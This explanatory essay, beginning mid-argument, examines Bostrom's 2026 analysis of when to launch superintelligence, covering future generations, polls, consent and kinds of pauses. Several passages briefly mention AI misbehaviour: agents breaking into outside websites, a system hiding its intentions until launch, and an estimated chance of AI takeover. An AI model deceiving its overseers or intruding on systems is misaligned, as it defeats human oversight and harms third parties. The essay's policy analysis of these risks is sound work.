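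The scale is partly arbitrary, though. If never launching isn't an option and the latest possible date is a century away, humanity's worst option is a launch today, which still has an 80% chance of success. The gap between humanity's best and worst options shrinks to 16 percentage points, so each point counts for more. Equal weights then give a wait of almost 16 years instead of 5.6. Normalising stops the larger number from automatically determining the date, but the date still depends on which options are included, and people can dispute that.

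### How much weight the living should get

One commenter on Bostrom's post argued that any theory in which more than 10²³ potential people count makes the interests of everyone alive today negligible. He called this "a ghastly moral stance" and said he would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous than he does. He thinks actions should usually benefit the billions of people who are alive now or soon will be. Bostrom added that governments, though they follow no single theory, act more as if they were serving their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might live in the distant future. They spend far more on amenities for the current population than on nuclear waste or the climate, and they often leave large debts to their successors.

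These arguments support giving living people more weight than simple addition does, but they don't support ignoring everyone else. Another commenter replied that governments may care less about future people and still care whether humanity goes extinct, even if everyone alive stays happy. Even with 80% of the weight on living people, the best wait in the table is three times as long as with 100%.

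The second commenter also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Suppose that people in 1700 had been offered a potion with a 90% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of giving them another 1,400 years each. Under the now-or-never model, they should have drunk it if it was their only chance, and most likely nobody would have been born since. People alive today were once only possible people, and they exist because no earlier generation took such a gamble. Someone who thinks that possible people have no claims can reply that this generation's never existing would have wronged nobody, but they must then accept that this includes themselves and everyone they know.

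### Publishing one half of the analysis

Bostrom originally meant to cover both views, but he explains in a note at the top of the forum version that he set the impersonal analysis aside to keep the text from growing even longer, and that he might never write it. When commenters objected, he defended a "divide and conquer strategy", arguing that if ethics is complicated, it may help to work out one element at a time before combining them. He also said that several of his earlier papers had examined mostly the impersonal view, which he considered even further from how governments make decisions, and asked whether those papers deserved the same criticism.

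Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote the 2026 paper in a "motte-and-bailey" way. They would use it to make the bold claim that AI development should speed up, and when someone objected, they would retreat to the modest claim that it is only a calculation about life expectancy. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said the same had happened with much of his other work.

Häggström blames Bostrom for making that retreat possible. He calls the sentence that limits the paper to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown the recommendations if anyone called them reckless. He also faults Bostrom for publishing this paper first, because the postponed analysis will come too late to influence anyone if a misaligned superintelligence arrives before it.

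Bostrom is right that studying one moral view at a time is normal in philosophy, and his paper's title says it concerns existing people. But he could have included future generations more easily than his explanation suggests. *Astronomical Waste* covers both views in seven pages, and the 2026 paper cites Binder's model in a footnote. One more table, using Binder's formula, would have shown readers that the same assumptions about AI can favour a launch in eight months or in 29 years, depending on whether future generations count.

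## Living people's wishes, consent and imperfect pauses

Someone who cares only about people alive today could work out how many years of life each launch date would give them, as Bostrom does, or ask them what they want. The two methods may give different answers.

If people want what is good for them according to Bostrom's models, their wishes should vary with age. He reasons that old people should prefer an earlier launch than young people because they are more likely to die during a long wait. People who are ill, poor or miserable should also prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, his formula implies that people who consider only their own years of life should want to wait about 27 years if they are 20, 18 if they are 40, nine if they are 60 and less than two if they are 80. A 90-year-old should want to launch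 at once. These figures use the death rates from the earlier example of 40-year-old decision-makers.

### What people tell pollsters

Pollsters have mostly asked Americans about the pace of AI in general. According to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), respondents to the Axios Harris poll chose between getting AI right, even if progress is slower, and moving fast at the risk of mistakes. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a survey in which voters chose between a careful approach that manages risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

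CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September 2026 survey on what AI might do and who should control it. That month, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC also asked whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. The overall result in the table comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and the age breakdown comes from Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026).

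| Poll | People asked | Overall result | By age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | American public | 77% prefer getting AI right, even if slower | Gen Z 74%, millennials 63%, baby boomers 91% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | 8 in 10 prefer a careful approach | Under-30s more cautious than those 65 and over |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Slow down, but don't stop | Views don't closely follow age |
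| AP-NORC, September 2026 | American adults | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Too fast: 70% of under-30s, 60% of those 60 and over |

A general wish to slow down is compatible with Bostrom's model, since at a starting risk of 50% nearly everyone under 90 should want some delay. The differences by age fit the model less well. Young people are more cautious in the Fox News and AP-NORC polls, as the model predicts, but the gap in the AP-NORC poll is only ten points. Politics could explain that gap, because older Americans are more likely to vote Republican, and Pointer reports a 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on the same question. In the Axios Harris poll, however, the oldest group was by far the most cautious.

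None of these questions mentioned death or a longer life, so they can't show how people would weigh the two. The wording also matters. Few people would say they oppose getting AI right, and a respondent who chose speed in the Fox News poll may have been thinking about China. But ignorance of the medical benefits doesn't fully explain people's caution, because most respondents to the CBS News poll thought AI could lead to medical breakthroughs and still wanted to slow it down.

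An older poll asked about superintelligence itself. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans in September 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and that 63% of voters said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and strong public support. The signatories chose to sign, so their number is weak evidence of what most people think.

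It is also unclear how many people want a much longer life. When the Pew Research Center asked about 2,000 American adults in 2013 whether they would have treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to 120 or more, 56% said no and 38% said yes. Some of those who declined may have pictured decades of frailty. Bostrom's models assume youthful health, and the survey did not ask about living 1,400 years in that condition.

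People who are old and ill seem to value their remaining time highly. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over to counter the idea that life loses its value after about 70. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who would make decisions for them underestimated this reluctance, and a year later the surviving patients were willing to give up even less. The study supports Bostrom's point, but someone who won't give up a month for perfect health may be just as unwilling to accept a 50% chance of dying at once.

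### Mistaken about their interests, or interested in something else

In a footnote, Bostrom lists reasons why people's stated wishes may differ from their interests. People may disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards, or hold religious or other beliefs that his paper sets aside. They may misunderstand what is good for them, or give pollsters the answer that sounds respectable. They may also care about other people, including future generations.

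Only some of these are reasons to trust the calculation over the poll. A man who wants to slow AI because he has never heard that it might cure his illness might change his mind once told. But if he wants to slow it because he would rather die at 80 than put his grandchildren at risk, he has made no mistake, and a model that counts his years of life doesn't measure what he wants.

Häggström objects that most people's preferences are far from the narrow concern with their own well-being that Bostrom's analysis assumes. He imagines asking an average person what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects them to be astonished by the question rather than to answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A defender of the calculation could reply that people are confused and would agree with it if they thought harder, which Häggström calls paternalism. He doesn't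 reject all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that accepts a 95% chance that everyone dies in order to give people very long lives.

His prediction is a guess, and astonishment isn't a considered answer. People who had never thought about heart surgery might be just as astonished if a stranger offered to stop their heart for an hour. But he is right that Bostrom's risk figures don't come from asking anyone. Even in the studies behind the model's risk aversion, people answered only for themselves.

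### Caring for the young and the old

Bostrom concludes that people's concern for their relatives might be "roughly a wash" in deciding when to launch. An old woman might accept a later launch for her grandson's sake, but he might accept an earlier one for hers. Bostrom finds the effect of friendship no clearer, since many friends of the very old have died and the very young haven't yet made many.

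With the death rates used above, if an 80-year-old grandmother and her 20-year-old grandson each consider only their own years, she wants to wait less than two years and he wants to wait 27. A wait of 5.7 years gives the two of them the most years in total. If each comes to care about the other's years half as much as their own, the best wait for the pair is still 5.7 years, because every year of either life counts one and a half times in the total. But each now wants a date closer to the other's. If they cared about each other as much as themselves, both would choose 5.7 years. Mutual concern could therefore be one reason why polls show so little difference between age groups.

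The effects cancel only if the two care equally about each other. Suppose the grandmother values her grandson's years as much as her own, while he values hers half as much as his. The best wait for the pair, counting their concern for each other, is then about seven years. Many families may be more like this, with grandparents who would give up more for their grandchildren than they would accept in return.

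Bostrom notes a further complication for prioritarians, who give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. If old people are worse off because they have less time left, their wishes get extra weight, including their wishes for the young. This would favour a slightly later launch, though he regards the effect as subtle.

People not yet born can't care about anyone alive today, so no concern in the other direction offsets the concern that living people have for them. Häggström says he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's discussion leaves this concern out. If many living people share it, someone who counts only the wishes of the living still has a reason to delay superintelligence.

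### Whether anyone agreed to the gamble

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026). Part of the complaint is that, whatever the odds, the companies are risking other people's lives as well as their own.

Consent is central to Häggström's 2025 paper *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a complete ban on superintelligence, which even he might consider a bit much. But he thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

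Bostrom's remark that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence suggests the reply that nobody agreed to grow old and die either. A government that bans superintelligence also decides for people who would rather take the risk, including some of the 62 million who will die in the coming year. Whichever option a society chooses, some people will die without having consented to that choice.

This shows that unanimous consent can't be the test, but not that consent is unnecessary. Bostrom himself uses surgery as a comparison, and a surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, even if the patient never agreed to have heart disease and the operation would probably save their life. Consent limits what people may do to one another, and ageing isn't something one person does to another. The reply works better against an enforced ban, which resembles a regulator keeping an untested drug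 from a dying patient. But the drug would endanger only the patient, whereas a launch would endanger everyone.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a possible cure. They recommend brain preservation instead, in the hope that later technology can revive people. Nobody has revived a preserved human brain, so the odds of success are unknown. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If everyone used brain preservation, the best wait would grow to about 17 years if it worked half the time, but by only a year if it worked one time in ten.

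Häggström's majority test requires something like democratic approval, which is weaker than individual consent but more practical. Surgery requires the patient's own consent, and a vote by other patients can't replace it. The people approving a launch would also have to know how uncertain its risk is. Volunteers in early drug trials accept unknown dangers too, but unlike people outvoted on a launch, they can refuse to take part.

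Requiring majority approval would probably delay a launch rather than prevent it, if people voted according to their own remaining years. Roughly half of the world's adults are over 40, and a 40-year-old in the earlier example should want to wait 18 years. A two-thirds majority would have to include people in their early thirties, who should want to wait 21 or 22 years. Voters who also cared about future generations would want to wait longer. American polls are a poor substitute for a worldwide vote.

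### Why an ideal date isn't a policy

Even if everyone agreed on a date, nobody would fully control when AGI arrives, and any attempt to change the timing would have other effects. Bostrom compares his analysis to finding the right setting on a knob, but points out that no such knob exists. Governments might also slow AI down through policies adopted for reasons unrelated to launch risk, such as taxing data centres, restricting chip exports or making it harder to lay off workers.

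He lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. For example, if a pause comes too early and people conclude that it was pointless, they may refuse another when it would do more good. Campaigners who warn of a disaster that doesn't happen may lose credibility.

Developers could also evade a pause by moving to another country or working in secret. Those who carried on would tend to be less scrupulous or less cooperative. Even if everyone complied, badly designed rules could have a similar result if companies spent their time on paperwork that didn't reduce the real dangers.

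An exemption from a pause for national security could shift work from civilian companies to the armed forces, which would be less open and more interested in destructive uses. Talk of a pause might itself convince governments that AI is a strategic prize worth racing for. Accusations of cheating on a treaty could lead to conflict.

A temporary pause could also become permanent, either by law or because officials kept extending it. Bostrom worries that the powers needed to enforce a pause might move the world towards totalitarianism. If computer hardware and algorithms kept improving during the pause, developers could make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ended.

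Bostrom's formulas leave all of this out, but a simple extension shows how much it could matter. In the next table, launch risk falls by 10% a year and the planned pause is the best one in his basic model. One column shows how likely a permanent ban would have to be to cancel the benefit of pausing. The other shows the same threshold for a pause that ends on time but achieves no safety progress, perhaps because of evasion.

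| Starting risk | Average remaining life: launch now | Average remaining life: pause as planned | Chance of a permanent ban that cancels the gain | Chance of a useless pause that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,120 years | 1,121 years | Under 0.1% | 4% |
| 50% | 700 years | 910 years | 24% | 60% |
| 80% | 280 years | 818 years | 69% | 88% |

Someone who puts today's launch risk at 20% should therefore reject even a slight chance of permanent delay, while someone who puts it at 80% should accept a pause that would probably never end. People who disagree about whether pauses are dangerous may be disagreeing about how risky it is to launch AI. The table covers only people alive today, and future generations would also lose a great deal from a permanent ban.

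### A company, a government or the world

Bostrom compares three ways of bringing about a pause. He finds one relatively attractive, in which the leading developer uses some of its lead over competitors to do extra safety work. This needs no new law or enforcement agency, and it can't easily become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the danger were clear enough, the competitor might agree to stop as well.

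The drawback is that such a pause may be short. Bostrom writes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. A pause of that length could still be useful, because in the earlier example of a late pause, the first three or four months brought more than half of the reduction in launch risk. But the leader would need to have a lead when AGI arrived and be willing to use it to pause.

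A government moratorium could last longer and bind every company in the country. It also carries more risk of bureaucracy, military control and leaders using AI to seize power. Bostrom thinks a moratorium would be less likely to become permanent if officials introduced it for practical reasons than if it grew out of a mass movement against AI. A government could instead allow deployment once a system met a safety standard. He thinks this might be better in theory, but doubts that anyone could write the criteria precisely enough.

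An international ban with inspections could stop companies from moving abroad and close the military loophole. But development could not continue anywhere, so Bostrom considers this the kind of pause most likely to end in giving up superintelligence permanently. If enforcement were weak, the least cooperative states would continue development alone. He views limited agreements more favourably. For example, if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and nearing dangerous systems, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

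The pauses least likely to become permanent are also the easiest for a competitor to cut short, a trade-off that Bostrom doesn't quite spell out. Such pauses suit someone who thinks launch risk is 20%, because they want only a brief pause. Someone who thinks it is 80% would need a pause of almost 14 years at the rates in the table, and no company has a lead that long.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Some companies slowed down in 2026. OpenAI says it paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, and Anthropic says it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Pointer reports that in September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns.

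These pauses are closest to Bostrom's first kind, since no law required them. But they came before AGI, too early for the safety windfall that Bostrom expects. They also followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside websites, which suggests that companies may need a visible failure before they stop. A system that hid its intentions until launch wouldn't fail visibly beforehand. OpenAI still seems to have been willing to hold back after its first pause, since it then cancelled the release. Bostrom fears that an early pause might use up that willingness.

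Company leaders also called for a wider slowdown. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, name Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among its supporters, and suggest that the leaders' motives may be partly self-serving but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Employees have also joined the call, including Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed an open letter in support. Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Thomas as putting the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%.

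Suppose such a slowdown delayed the launch by a year or two. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, a one-year delay raises average remaining life from 700 years to 752, and a two-year delay raises it to 794. If competitors evaded the slowdown and the risk didn't fall, a two-year delay would instead shorten average remaining life by 32 years. If the risk started at 20%, even a successful two-year slowdown would shorten it by about two years. So the proposal is well worth trying for someone with Thomas's fears, and close to neutral for someone who thinks AI is much safer.

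Government action has been harder to obtain. President Trump dismissed calls for more regulation because he wants the United States to keep its lead over China, and major AI companies' accord with the White House is voluntary. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari urges Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. According to Pointer, none of the AI regulation bills proposed by members of both parties was likely to advance soon.

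Others want an agreement between the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project has published Plan A, a proposal for slowing development through such an agreement. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence and a deal that each country could verify. He thinks AI probably won't improve itself explosively, but considers the possibility serious enough to prepare for.

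Bostrom discussed the trade-off again in his a16z interview, which IBTimes UK dates to 19 November 2026. According to a Ukrainian summary, RBC-Ukraine's *Люди зможуть жити до 1400 років*, he said that extra time could in theory make advanced AI safer and reduce the risk of extinction, but that millions of people die during each year of delay. He called the choice difficult and said it depended on many factors. This is more cautious than his paper's claim that surgery is the right analogy, and it leaves open whether the slowdowns proposed that autumn would do more good than harm.

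### Whether pausing now would lose the best chance

Some people fear that a pause now would forfeit humanity's best opportunity to build superintelligence. Today only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and their leaders at least talk about the danger. If they stop while hardware and algorithms improve, less careful groups may be able to train such models later. In Bostrom's extreme case, dangerous models would run on ordinary consumer computers. Another fear is that nobody would build superintelligence at all. Someone who expects war, economic decline or environmental damage to weaken civilisation might think that a generation that gives up the attempt won't get another chance.

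Supporters of an early pause reply that a pause takes time to organise. A contributor to *Debate series*, an older Effective Altruism Forum discussion of whether to push for a pause, argues that governments need to negotiate treaties, win public support and prevent leaks before they can stop anything. If they begin only when tests show that a model is dangerous, they may finish too late. But the contributor concedes that nobody knows how to sustain a pause for more than a few years if hardware and algorithms continue to improve.

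Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gives a different reason to slow down early. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says he thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and oversight to stop later, when it matters most. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. On this view, Bostrom's advice to move quickly at first is dangerous while developers can't yet stop, and slowing down now makes the late pause he recommends more likely to happen.

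A slowdown is also less risky than a halt, because companies that keep training models, only more slowly, keep their staff, their equipment and most of their lead, and so are less likely to lose the chance to build superintelligence. The fear of decline applies mainly to a long and complete stop. For people alive today, the table above gives a rough limit on the acceptable chance of losing superintelligence for good. At a 50% launch risk, the best pause is still worth attempting if that chance is below about one in four. For a two-year delay, which brings less safety, the limit is about one in eight.
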